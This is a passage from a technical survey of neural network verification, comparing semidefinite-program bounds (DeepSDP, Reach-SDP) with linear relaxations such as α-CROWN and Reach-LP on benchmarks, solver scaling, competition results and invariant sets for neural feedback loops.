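With one hidden layer, the exact method was about 20 times faster than DeepSDP, so there is no reason to use a semidefinite program. With two layers, DeepSDP overestimated the maximum by 24%, while the linear program overestimated it by a factor of 3.7. For deeper networks, the table shows which bound is smaller but not how loose each one is. DeepSDP's bound grows more than fourfold with each further layer, but some of that growth reflects growth in the exact maximum, which nearly doubles from one layer to two. Gradient ascent on the same networks would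 have given lower bounds on the maximum for comparison.

DeepSDP and SDR both use the exact description of each ReLU, so DeepSDP's advantage probably comes from coupling neurons. The two bounds are almost equal with one layer and differ by 22% with five, which fits this explanation because Fazlyab and colleagues found that couplings help mainly between layers. However, they do not state which couplings they used for this table or how wide the layers were.

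The figures for the linear program understate what linear relaxations can do today. They come from an early method based on weak duality. Every feasible point of the dual program gives a valid bound, so the method can compute a bound in a single pass through the network without searching for the best one. IBP's wide intervals in the deeper layers also hurt the triangle relaxation more than the exact quadratic description.

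Current tools do more on both points. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a description of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. It uses gradient ascent to optimize the linear bounds of the hidden layers and the output together. If the result is still too loose, it splits the problem into cases (branch and bound) and adds cutting planes, which are further valid inequalities. The table of Fazlyab and colleagues includes no comparable method.

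### A benchmark with tanh networks

Khalife and colleagues more recently compared the quadratic constraints they had fitted to the $\tanh$ curve with NNV, CORA and α-CROWN, the bounding part of α,β-CROWN without splitting. They varied the number of inputs (10, 20 or 40), hidden layers (2, 4 or 6) and neurons per layer (16, 32 or 64). For each of the 27 shapes, they generated 100 random networks with two outputs and let every input range over $[-1,1]$.

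The next table shows how much wider each alternative's output intervals were than those of the semidefinite program with fitted constraints. A negative number means the alternative was tighter. "Generic" is the same program with only the sector $[0,1]$ and the bound $1-y^2 \ge 0$.

| Inputs | Layers × width | Generic | NNV | CORA | α-CROWN | Time, fitted SDP | Time, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
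| 10 | 2 × 16 | +72.4% | +35.7% | +15.8% | −1.5% | 0.59 s | 3.35 s |
| 10 | 6 × 16 | +94.7% | +57.2% | +10.7% | −24.5% | 3.66 s | 23.2 s |
| 10 | 2 × 64 | +87.7% | +68.8% | +25.1% | +2.0% | 10.8 s | 4.03 s |
| 10 | 6 × 64 | +87.7% | +82.8% | +22.4% | +10.1% | 301 s | 22.6 s |
| 40 | 2 × 16 | +38.7% | +35.5% | +15.7% | +2.6% | 1.65 s | 3.80 s |
| 40 | 6 × 16 | +93.3% | +61.4% | +10.0% | −13.8% | 6.29 s | 22.4 s |
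| 40 | 2 × 64 | +73.0% | +65.4% | +22.7% | +18.7% | 17.7 s | 3.29 s |
| 40 | 6 × 64 | +84.4% | +87.6% | +29.1% | +24.8% | 378 s | 21.7 s |

With generic constraints, the semidefinite program was looser on average than CORA for every shape. Its intervals were at least 38.7% wider than the fitted program's, while CORA's were 10.0% to 36.4% wider and α-CROWN's at most 26.6% wider. It was also slower, taking 0.36 to 17.6 seconds for the shapes in the table, while CORA took at most 0.13 seconds. For $\tanh$ networks, the semidefinite program is competitive only with a good description of the activation. Khalife and colleagues did not test local sectors, which would add no multipliers, so the benchmark does not show how much of the fitted program's gain in tightness local sectors could recover.

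NNV's intervals were 35.5% to 103.8% wider than those from the semidefinite program with fitted quadratics. α-CROWN's were closer, and which method was tighter depended on the network's shape. With 16 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's intervals were 7.9% narrower on average, and with six such layers and ten inputs they were 24.5% narrower. With 64 neurons per layer, the semidefinite program was tighter for every depth and number of inputs. α-CROWN probably does better on narrow, deep networks because it fits its lines to each neuron's own interval, whereas the fitted quadratics have to hold on all of $[-20,20]$.

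Running times in the table show the opposite pattern, with the semidefinite program faster than α-CROWN on the narrow networks and slower on the wide ones. It was both faster and tighter only for two layers of 16 neurons with 40 inputs, where it was 2.6% tighter. But α-CROWN ran on a GPU on Google's Colab service, while the other tools ran in MATLAB on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9 processor. α-CROWN took about as long for 16 neurons per layer as for 64, so most of its time on these networks may be overhead that a faster implementation could reduce. It also stopped after 20 optimization steps, and more steps might have narrowed its intervals.

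### Why wide layers favour quadratic constraints

A small ReLU layer shows one way in which linear relaxations lose precision as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow. Let $v = Hx$ with

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad x \in [-1,1]^4, \qquad y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_i),$$

and look for an upper bound on $y_1+y_2+y_3+y_4$. Each pre-activation ranges over $[-4,4]$, so the upper edge of its triangle is $(v_i+4)/2$. The four pre-activations add up to $4x_1$, so the edges add up to $8+2x_1$, and the linear program returns 10. Without splitting, no method that relaxes each neuron separately by linear inequalities can prove a smaller bound.

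The true maximum is 6, at $x = (1,1,1,-1)$. DeepSDP proves it with nothing but the input limits and the sectors:

$$6-\sum_i y_i = \tfrac12\sum_j(1-x_j^2) + (1-x_1^2) + \tfrac12\sum_i y_i(v_i-y_i) + \tfrac18\sum_i(2y_i-v_i-2)^2 + (1-x_1)^2 .$$

The identity works because the rows of $H$ are orthogonal, which gives $\sum_i v_i^2 = 4\sum_j x_j^2 \le 16$. One pre-activation can reach 4, but then the other three are zero. The triangles ignore this trade-off because their upper edges depend only on the end points of the intervals, as if every neuron could be near its extreme at once.

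The gap grows with the size of the layer. Replacing $H$ by $\begin{bmatrix} H & H\\ H & -H\end{bmatrix}$ doubles the number of inputs and neurons. After two doublings, with 16 of each, the linear program gives 136 and the semidefinite program gives the exact value, 40. With 64 of each, the two values are 2,080 and 288. For $n$ inputs and $n$ neurons, the linear bound is too large by a factor of roughly $\sqrt n$.

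Rows of random weights are also nearly orthogonal when there are many inputs. This is consistent with the benchmark, where the semidefinite program generally gained on α-CROWN as the number of inputs rose from 10 to 40, in addition to improving with width. However, training can align the rows of a weight matrix, so results on random networks may overstate how well the quadratic method performs on trained ones.

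### A trained controller

Results for the one trained $\tanh$ network in the study by Khalife and colleagues, a controller for a fixed-wing aircraft, are consistent with this. The network has 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs. They bounded the outputs in two planes, using 180 facet directions in each. On average, the bounds from the fitted constraints were 6.4% tighter than NNV's but only 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's. Computing all the bounds took 28.5 seconds with the fitted constraints, 18.6 with NNV, 3.6 with α-CROWN and 0.19 with CORA.

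For the random networks of the same hidden size and 40 inputs, α-CROWN's intervals were 18.7% wider. Results from a single controller can't show how much of that advantage generally remains after training, but a gain of 1.2% would rarely affect whether a controller can be proved safe. Khalife and colleagues also confirmed the semidefinite program's bounds with α,β-CROWN, so a verifier that uses splitting can reach the same precision on this network.

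The timings also call for caution. One bound for the controller took 0.08 seconds, while at most four bounds for a random network with ten inputs and the same hidden layers took 10.8 seconds. Khalife and colleagues do not explain why each bound took more than 30 times as long for the random network.

On the ACAS Xu networks, which are trained ReLU controllers, the quadratic method had a clearer lead in precision, with output intervals about a quarter as wide as α-CROWN's. But its solver needs 258 seconds for one bound. In that time, α-CROWN could bound the output over about 80 smaller input boxes, enough to halve the range of each of the five inputs and halve some of them again. Khalife and colleagues argue that the long offline computation is acceptable for safety-critical systems and that their method gives its bounds in a single pass. However, many fast passes may work as well as one slow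 pass for a user who only wants a proof. A fair test would give both methods the same total time, which their experiments do not do.

### How the solving time grows

Most of these experiments used interior-point solvers, which keep the matrix $M$ of the LMI strictly negative definite while they search. The solver adds a barrier, $-\log\det(-M)$, to the objective. This barrier grows without limit as an eigenvalue of $M$ approaches zero. The solver takes Newton steps while gradually reducing the barrier's weight. The number of steps is usually a few dozen and depends little on the size of the problem.

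The work is in each step. If $M_i$ is the matrix that belongs to multiplier $i$, a Newton step solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients are

$$\operatorname{trace}\left(M^{-1}M_i\,M^{-1}M_j\right).$$

The solver's linear system has a coefficient for every pair of multipliers. Nearly all of these coefficients are nonzero even when the $M_i$ are sparse, because the inverse of a sparse matrix is usually full. With $p$ multipliers, the solver stores about $p^2$ numbers and factors the system in about $p^3/3$ operations. Without coupling, $p$ is proportional to the number of neurons $n$, so time grows roughly like $n^3$ and memory like $n^2$. Coupling all pairs of neurons makes $p$ proportional to $n^2$, so time grows roughly like $n^6$ and memory like $n^4$.

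Fazlyab and colleagues analyzed a network with four layers of 100 neurons. The Newton system of the uncoupled program for this network takes 12 megabytes in double precision. Coupling every pair of neurons would increase that to 52 gigabytes, and factoring the system would take about 300,000 times as many operations. Fazlyab and colleagues call full coupling infeasible even for medium-sized networks.

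The times Khalife and colleagues measured follow the cubic rule fairly well. With ten inputs and 64 neurons per layer, going from two layers to six triples the number of neurons and multiplies the time by 28, close to $3^3 = 27$. The number of constraints per neuron also matters. On the six-layer networks, the fitted description, with nine multipliers per neuron, took about 21 times as long as the generic one, with two. If the cubic growth continued, bounds that take five minutes with 384 neurons would take about two months for a fully connected network with 10,000.

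Two changes to the programs reduce this work. The chordal decomposition of Xue and colleagues splits the large LMI and helps most in deep networks with narrow layers. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) certifies an image against all competing classes with one program and removes neurons with a known mode, but still takes an average of 35 to 98 minutes per image, depending on the classifier.

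α-CROWN avoids large systems of equations altogether. Its backward substitution needs only matrix multiplications, which a GPU performs quickly and for many cases in parallel. Each pass is less precise, but the verifier can afford thousands of them.

### Standing in the verification competition

Results from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, show what this approach can handle. The organizers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost and limit the time for each instance (a network and a property). A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

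Thirteen tools competed in July 2026. α,β-CROWN came first, and NNV and CORA were fifth and sixth. Ladner and colleagues reproduce each team's description of its tool, and none of the descriptions mentions semidefinite programming. The recurring methods are linear bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, most of them combined with splitting.

Most networks in the competition are far larger than those in the experiments above. The largest network Khalife and colleagues tested has 384 hidden neurons and about 24,000 parameters.

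| Competition benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Time limit per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 min on average |

α,β-CROWN entered all the benchmarks, though entering one does not mean solving every instance. Another set of results gives a better idea of its success rate. The proposer of a new benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on six convolutional image classifiers, with 10,000 properties each and a limit of 1,000 seconds. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or 5%. Certified training had prepared these classifiers for verification, so the rate would probably be worse for ordinary ones.

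Much of this success depends on splitting. The organizers' baseline tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once without splitting, finished ninth. Published comparisons between semidefinite programs and α-CROWN therefore omit much of what the leading linear verifiers can do.

The competition does not measure tightness directly. If a fast method already proves a property, a tighter bound adds nothing to the score, and a semidefinite relaxation rarely produces a counterexample when the property is false. The absence of semidefinite programs also reflects which teams chose to enter. One of the smaller benchmarks contains control-system networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and its properties cover the entire bounded state space. Quadratic constraints could be tried there, but no team has yet shown how they would perform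 within the time limits.

Even on ACAS Xu, the time limits would be hard to meet. The strongest program of Khalife and colleagues takes more than twice the allowed 116 seconds to compute a single bound, though the uncoupled version would finish within the limit.

### Where the extra precision pays

On the available evidence, the semidefinite program is worth trying on fully connected networks with up to a few hundred neurons, several dozen per layer, when the analysis has to run only once. The case for it is stronger when the network has many inputs, because a verifier can't then make up for loose bounds just by dividing the input set evenly. Halving the range of each input produces 32 boxes for five inputs but about a trillion for 40. The verifier can still split on individual neurons, as α,β-CROWN does, and no experiment described here compares that strategy with a semidefinite program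 at equal time.

The semidefinite program is best used only on properties that a fast verifier has left unresolved. It is poorly suited to narrow, deep $\tanh$ networks, where α-CROWN gave tighter bounds, and for a single hidden layer of ReLUs an exact method may finish sooner. The general-purpose solvers used in these experiments are not feasible for image classifiers with millions of parameters.

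The extra precision may be more useful inside another verifier than as a final answer. On ACAS Xu, the neuron intervals from the semidefinite programs also tightened α-CROWN's bounds. Such intervals remain valid after a split, so a branch-and-bound verifier would have to run the slow computation only once and could reuse the intervals in thousands of fast ones.

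## Reachable sets of a feedback loop with Reach-SDP

The programs so far bound a network's output in a single pass. Reach-SDP, the method of Hu and colleagues, adds the plant's dynamics to DeepSDP's matrix inequality so that a semidefinite program bounds the state one step later. Repeating the computation bounds the state for as many steps as needed.

### The loop and the property

The plant is linear, but its matrices may change over time:

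$$x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + B_t u_t + c_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is the control and $c_t$ is a known outside influence, such as gravity. The actuators have limits $\underline{u}_t \le u_t \le \bar{u}_t$, so $u_t$ is the network's output $f(x_t)$ clipped to this range.

Let $\mathcal{R}_t$ be the set of states that the loop can reach at time $t$ from the initial set $\mathcal{X}_0$. The user chooses a number of steps $N$, a goal set $\mathcal{G}$ and, for each step, a set $\mathcal{D}_t$ to avoid. The reach-avoid property is

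$$\mathcal{R}_N \subseteq \mathcal{G} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{R}_t \cap \mathcal{D}_t = \emptyset \ \text{ for } t = 0,\dots,N .$$

Reach-SDP computes larger sets $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_t \supseteq \mathcal{R}_t$ and checks the two conditions on them. If the conditions hold for $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_t$, they also hold for $\mathcal{R}_t$. The property covers only $N$ steps; guarantees for all time need a Lyapunov function or an invariant set.

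### Actuator limits as two layers

Reach-SDP clips the network's output with the two extra ReLU layers described for DeepSDP. The first layer, with value $x^{\ell+1}$, raises outputs below the lower limit to that limit. The second, with value $x^{\ell+2}$, reduces outputs above the upper limit to that limit, so the control $u_t$ is $x^{\ell+2}$.

Relaxing these layers can loosen the bounds. If pre-activation bounds show that the controller never reaches its limits, the extra neurons are always active and relaxing them doesn't loosen the bounds.

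### One program for one step

As in DeepSDP, we stack the values of all layers into one vector, now $z = (x^0, x^1, \dots, x^{\ell+2}, 1)$ with $x^0 = x_t$. The next state is an affine function of this vector,

$$x_{t+1} = A_t x^0 + B_t x^{\ell+2} + c_t ,$$

so $(x_{t+1}, 1) = C_{\mathrm{out}}\,z$ for a matrix $C_{\mathrm{out}}$ that holds $A_t$ in the columns for $x^0$, $B_t$ in those for $x^{\ell+2}$ and $c_t$ in the last column. Its bottom row copies the final 1, and all other entries are zero.

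The plant appears nowhere else. The matrices for the input set and the activations have the same form as before, and the condition is again $M_{\mathrm{in}} + M_{\mathrm{mid}} + M_{\mathrm{out}} \preceq 0$, with $M_{\mathrm{out}} = C_{\mathrm{out}}^\top S\, C_{\mathrm{out}}$. The soundness proof still holds with $x_{t+1}$ in place of $f(x)$. The same theory covers a plant that changes over time, since each step uses its own $A_t$, $B_t$, $c_t$ and limits.

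Reach-SDP encloses the next states in a polytope or an ellipsoid, just as DeepSDP encloses a network's outputs. The resulting set $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_{t+1}$ is the input set of the next program. Every state in $\mathcal{R}_{t+1}$ comes from a state in $\mathcal{R}_t \subseteq \bar{\mathcal{R}}_t$, so by induction each computed set contains the corresponding reachable set.

### Two experiments

The first test is a double integrator, an object whose acceleration is the control. Its state consists of position and velocity, and one step lasts a second:

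$$x_{t+1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1&1\\ 0&1\end{bmatrix}x_t + \begin{bmatrix} 0.5\\ 1\end{bmatrix}u_t, \qquad -1 \le u_t \le 1 .$$

Hu and colleagues built a model predictive controller, which optimizes the controls for the next ten steps, applies the first one, and repeats. They then trained a ReLU network with layers of 10 and 5 neurons to imitate it, using 2,420 pairs of states and controls. The certificate applies to the network, which may not match the predictive controller in every state.

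The initial positions range from 2.5 to 3 and the initial velocities from $-0.25$ to 0.25. The goal is to have both between $-0.25$ and 0.25 after six steps, while keeping the position within $\pm5$ and the velocity within $\pm1$ throughout. Computing a polytope with eight facets at each step takes 48 semidefinite programs, each with a matrix of only 20 rows. The computed polytopes satisfied all the conditions.

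The second test is a quadrotor whose state consists of three positions and three velocities. Its horizontal acceleration depends on the tangents of the pitch angle $\theta$ and the roll angle $\phi$, so the model is nonlinear in the angles. Hu and colleagues make the plant linear, without approximation, by taking $\tan\theta$, $\tan\phi$ and the thrust as the controls. Because the tangent is increasing on the allowed range of $\pm20$ degrees, limits on the angles become limits on the new controls. This substitution works because the model treats the angles as inputs that can change instantly. A model that included the aircraft's rotation would stay nonlinear.

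The controller has two layers of 32 neurons and was trained on 4,531 samples from a nonlinear model predictive controller. The initial set is an ellipsoid with radius 0.05 in each position and 0.01 in each velocity. Reach-SDP computed an ellipsoid for each of ten 0.1-second steps, and the last one lay inside the goal region for the positions.

However, the state constraints listed for this example cannot be right. They limit each velocity to $\pm1$, but the second position starts at 4.65 or more and must be at most 3.5 one second later, which requires an average speed of at least 1.15. The verified property can therefore include the position limits but not the velocity limits.

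Hu and colleagues plot the computed sets around the exact ones for both examples, but they don't report running times or a measure of tightness.

### Why the plant belongs in the same program

One could instead bound the network's output with any verifier and then add the plant's motion. This discards the link between the state and the control. Consider the loop

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t) = -x_t ,$$

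which moves every state to zero in one step. Starting from $[-1,1]$, the control also ranges over $[-1,1]$, so separate analysis gives $[-2,2]$ for the next state, then $[-4,4]$, and so on. The loop seems to diverge even though the bounds on the network are exact.

Reach-SDP does better. With $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the next state is $x-y_1+y_2$, and

$$\left(x-y_1+y_2-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac14(1-x^2)+y_2(-x-y_2)+\tfrac12y_1+\tfrac12(y_1-x) = -\left(\tfrac12-y_2-\tfrac x2\right)^2 \le 0$$

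proves that it is at most $\frac12$. By symmetry it is at least $-\frac12$, and each further step halves the interval again. A better bound is impossible with these constraints, even with slope coupling. To see this, let $x$ be 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, $y_1 = 0$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. All the constraints hold on average, and the next state averages $\frac12$.

### How errors accumulate

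Each step of the recursion encloses the true set in a polytope or an ellipsoid. The next program includes the extra states in this enclosure as if the loop could reach them, so the sets can grow even without a network. Suppose an uncontrolled plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step. A square returns to its original position after eight steps, but enclosing it in an upright box at every step multiplies the width by $\sqrt2$ each time. After eight steps the box has 256 times the true area.

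The shape we use to enclose the reachable set determines how much precision we lose. If we add the diagonal directions, as in the double integrator example, the polytope matches the rotating square exactly. Propagating an ellipsoid also loses no precision here, because an invertible linear map takes an ellipsoid to another ellipsoid.

In a loop with a network, a larger set also makes the next over-approximation looser, because it widens the pre-activation intervals. Fewer neurons then have a known mode, and the constraints on the others become weaker. A loop that brings its states closer together counteracts both effects, since it also shrinks the part of the set that the loop cannot actually reach.

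The type of certificate also affects the result, even in the one-dimensional loop above, where polytopes and ellipsoids are both intervals. The ellipsoid version has to bound the square of the next state. If $x$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability and $y_1 = y_2 = 0$, all the constraints hold on average, and the mean square of the next state is 1. The smallest ellipsoid that Reach-SDP can certify is therefore $[-1,1]$, and the recursion never shrinks it.

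### Several steps in one program

To avoid wrapping, we can stack the layer values of several steps into one vector and bound only the final state. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) applies this idea to linear relaxations to find the states from which a loop can reach a target set. Its linear programs require a whole sequence of later states and controls to satisfy the relaxed network's constraints at every step. Hu and colleagues use only the step-by-step recursion.

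For ellipsoids, a single semidefinite program covering all the steps is at least as tight as the recursion. In the recursion, the second step's certificate uses the first ellipsoid's inequality, scaled by a multiplier. The first step's certificate bounds that inequality's expression below by a weighted sum of the first step's quadratic constraints. Substituting this sum into the second certificate gives a certificate for both steps together.

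This argument fails for polytopes, because the recursion multiplies pairs of facet inequalities. Certificates for the individual facets do not provide one for their product. The small loop shows the consequence:

| Method, starting from $[-1,1]$ | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| True set | $\{0\}$ | $\{0\}$ |
| Network and plant separately | $[-2,2]$ | $[-4,4]$ |
| Reach-SDP with an ellipsoid | $[-1,1]$ | $[-1,1]$ |
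| Reach-SDP with facets | $[-\frac12,\frac12]$ | $[-\frac14,\frac14]$ |
| Both steps in one program | – | $[-\frac12,\frac12]$ |

The last row assumes that the single program does not couple neurons from different steps. Its interval is twice as wide as the recursion's, even though it does not enclose the intermediate set in a simpler shape. The missing fact is $\frac14-x_1^2 \ge 0$, the product of the two facets after the first step. Adding it to the single program restores the tighter bound. It therefore makes sense to run the recursion first and then add its sets to the single program as extra facts.

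The larger program takes much more computation. For ten steps of the quadrotor, its matrix has 707 rows instead of 77. Solving time grows as the cube of the number of neurons, so the ten-step program takes about 1,000 times as long as a single step, or 100 times as long as all ten steps of the recursion. Combining two or three steps at a time would be a compromise.

### Linear relaxation and a divided initial set

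*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) replaces the semidefinite program with a linear one, called Reach-LP. CROWN first bounds each control input above and below by affine functions of the state. To bound $a^\top x_{t+1}$ from above, Reach-LP uses an input's upper function if that input's coefficient in $a^\top B_t$ is nonnegative and its lower function otherwise. This gives an affine function of $x_t$, which is easy to maximize over the current set. Because the bounds on the control depend on the state, Reach-LP preserves the coupling between plant and controller.

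Their second idea is to divide the initial set into 16 cells, follow each cell separately through all the steps, and take the union of the results. They tested both ideas on the double integrator, first with a controller of two five-neuron layers. The later journal article *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) repeats the comparison with a faster version of Reach-LP. The error in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1.

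| Method | Time, first paper | Error | Time, journal article | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 s | 206 | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 347.14 s | 19.35 | 670.26 s | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 s | 848 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 9.87 s | 19.87 | 0.263 s | 34 |

The first paper claims sets ten times tighter than those of Reach-SDP in half the time. The table supports this, but it compares Reach-LP, the linear relaxation, with 16 cells to Reach-SDP with one. (A figure caption in the paper swaps the two factors, giving a tenfold speed-up and a twofold gain in tightness.) On the undivided set, Reach-LP is about four times looser. Dividing the set reduces the error of Reach-SDP by a factor of 11 and that of Reach-LP by 43, after which the two errors are practically equal. The gain in tightness therefore comes entirely from dividing the set, which the speed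 of Reach-LP makes practical.

In the journal article, the semidefinite program still has a lower error after the division, 12 compared with 34 for Reach-LP, but it takes about 2,500 times as long. In that time, Reach-LP could process about 40,000 cells instead of 16, which would very likely close the gap.

Two features of the test favour Reach-LP. The state has only two dimensions, so four intervals per coordinate make 16 cells, whereas the quadrotor's six dimensions would need 4,096. The semidefinite programs are also small, with roughly 15 rows, and should take a solver a small fraction of a second. Much of the 20 seconds may therefore be overhead from the general Python modelling package that Everett and colleagues used to run Reach-SDP. But overhead does not explain why Reach-SDP slows down as the controller gets deeper. With ten layers of five neurons, it took more than 800 seconds,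 while Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds.

Dividing the set works well because more neurons have a known mode on a small cell. In the one-dimensional loop, cutting $[-1,1]$ at zero fixes the mode of both neurons on each half, and every method that analyses network and plant together then finds the exact answer. Even fast and sophisticated bounds are of little use if they treat network and plant separately. The journal article also tested two methods that do this, and their errors were 70,218 and 654,556.

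An error of 206 means the box has 207 times the area of the true set, but the controller shrinks the true set so much that the box can still be small. In a five-step reach-avoid test in the first paper, Reach-SDP still proved the property on the undivided set. Of the four methods, only Reach-LP on the undivided set failed.

### Tools for neural feedback loops in 2025 and 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verifying continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for plants with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five participating tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. The first four returned the next year, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). Both years used the same 12 benchmarks. The organizers do not rank the tools, but the competition shows which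 methods the tools' developers currently use.

None of the tool descriptions mentions quadratic constraints or semidefinite programming.

| Tool | Controller | Plant or loop |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | reachability methods for linear and nonlinear plants |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN | Taylor models, with splitting of the initial set |
| immrax | linear bounds from CROWN | intervals or polytopes |
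| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models |
| NNV (2025 only) | star sets | CORA's methods for nonlinear plants |

A Taylor model is a polynomial together with an interval that bounds its error. CROWN-Reach combines these polynomials symbolically with the linear bounds on the controller, so it keeps track of how the control depends on the state, as Reach-LP does. Results are harder to compare because immrax assumes that the controller acts continuously, while the benchmarks update it only at fixed time intervals. The 2025 report attributes conflicting results on two benchmarks to this difference.

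Reach-SDP's absence from the competition is little evidence of how precise it is. In its published form, it requires a linear plant in discrete time, while the competition's plants evolve in continuous time and many are nonlinear. One benchmark, for example, is a simple car model whose motion involves the sine and cosine of its heading, with a controller that has 500 neurons in one hidden layer.

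Quadratic constraints can also describe some nonlinear plants. A new variable $s$ with the quadratic equation $s = x_1x_2$ can replace a product of two state variables, and repeating this step handles any polynomial. Everett and colleagues use such equations in a semidefinite relaxation that extends Reach-LP to polynomial plants. Reach-SDP could include these equations in the same matrix inequality as the controller's constraints, but the matrix would be larger.

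Developers of competing tools also object mainly to the size of the matrix. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write that semidefinite and similar methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs and parallel computation. Their verifier can process tens of thousands of subsets of the state space at once. They have an interest in the comparison, but Reach-SDP's running times on networks with a few dozen neurons also suggest that it scales poorly.

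## Regions of attraction and invariant sets of neural feedback loops

To extend the guarantees of Reach-SDP to all later times, we need an invariant set, which the loop's state never leaves once inside. An equilibrium's region of attraction is the set of all initial states from which the loop converges to that equilibrium, so it contains any invariant set in which every trajectory converges to it.

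### An invariant box

A single reachability step can prove invariance. If an over-approximation of the next states from a set lies inside the same set, then by induction the loop stays there forever. The developers of DeepSDP tested this idea on the loop

$$x^+ = 1.2\begin{bmatrix} 1&1\\ 0&1\end{bmatrix}x + \begin{bmatrix} 1\\ 0.5\end{bmatrix}u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1,$$

where $x^+$ is the state one step later and both coordinates have to stay within $\pm5$. The controller is a ReLU network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons that imitates a model predictive controller. The largest invariant box they found has a half-width of 0.65, which is only 1.7% of the permitted area.

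Most of this loss comes from the shape of the set. At the corner $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ of a box, the next first coordinate is $2.4\varepsilon+u$. Since $u$ cannot go below $-1$, the box can be invariant only if $2.4\varepsilon-1 \le \varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon \le 0.714$. This bound applies to any controller with these limits, and DeepSDP reaches 91% of the greatest possible width. A larger invariant set would have to leave out the corners where both coordinates have the same sign.

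Invariance alone does not prove convergence, because the state could keep moving around inside the box. To prove convergence, we need a Lyapunov function.

### A scalar loop

Consider

$$x^+ = 1.2x - w, \qquad w = \tanh(x).$$

The state would grow by 20% per step without the control $w$. The closed loop has equilibria at 0 and at $\pm4.9995$, where $\tanh(x) = 0.2x$. If the state starts beyond the outer equilibria, the control is too weak to stop it from growing without limit. If it starts between them, it converges to zero, so the region of attraction is the interval $(-4.9995,\,4.9995)$.

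The global sector $[0,1]$ for $\tanh$ cannot prove any of this, because it allows $w = 0$. A local sector on $[-v,v]$ has the lower slope $\tanh(v)/v$ instead of zero. Take $V(x) = x^2$ and the identity

$$(1.2x-w)^2 - x^2 + \tfrac52\,(w-0.2x)(x-w) = -\tfrac32\,(w-0.2x)^2 .$$

The first two terms are the change in $V$ in one step. If $\tanh(v)/v > 0.2$, then $w-0.2x$ and $x-w$ both have the sign of $x$ for every nonzero $x$ in $[-v,v]$. Their product is positive, so $V$ decreases. The next state is therefore closer to zero, so it stays in $[-v,v]$, where the sector is valid. This argument holds for every $v$ below 4.9995, so the certificates together cover the entire region of attraction.

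This result requires three conditions to hold together. In one dimension an ellipsoid is an interval, which is the shape of the true region. There is only one constraint, so the S-lemma applies and the multiplier adds no conservatism. The sector's lower slope equals $\tanh(x)/x$ at the ends of the interval, where the real loop comes closest to escaping.

### Local sectors and a Lyapunov function

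The theorem of Yin and colleagues extends this argument to networks with many neurons and plants with several states. Let $x_\star$ be the equilibrium, $v_\star$ the vector of all pre-activations there and $w_\star$ the corresponding outputs. Tildes denote deviations from these values, for example $\tilde x = x-x_\star$. The biases cancel, and the loop becomes

$$\tilde x^+ = A\tilde x + BK\tilde w, \qquad \tilde v = N_x\tilde x + N_w\tilde w,$$

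where $K$ applies the network's last weight matrix to the outputs of the last hidden layer.

Suppose each neuron $i$ satisfies an offset sector $[\alpha_i,\beta_i]$ around its equilibrium on some interval. With the Lyapunov function $V = \tilde x^\top P\tilde x$, the first condition is

$$(A\tilde x+BK\tilde w)^\top P\,(A\tilde x+BK\tilde w) - \tilde x^\top P\tilde x + \sum_i\lambda_i(\tilde w_i-\alpha_i\tilde v_i)(\beta_i\tilde v_i-\tilde w_i) < 0$$

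for all $\tilde x$ and $\tilde w$ that are not both zero. With fixed sectors, the matrix of this quadratic form is affine in $P$ and the multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$, so the condition is an LMI with one row per state and one per neuron.

The second condition makes sure that the sectors hold wherever we use them. Let $W_i$ be the $i$-th row of the first weight matrix, and let the interval for this neuron extend a distance $\delta_i$ to either side of its equilibrium value. On the ellipsoid $V \le 1$, the largest value of $W_i\tilde x$ is $\sqrt{W_iP^{-1}W_i^\top}$. It must not exceed $\delta_i$, which is equivalent to

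$$\begin{bmatrix} \delta_i^2 & W_i\\ W_i^\top & P\end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

Interval bound propagation then gives the intervals for the deeper layers.

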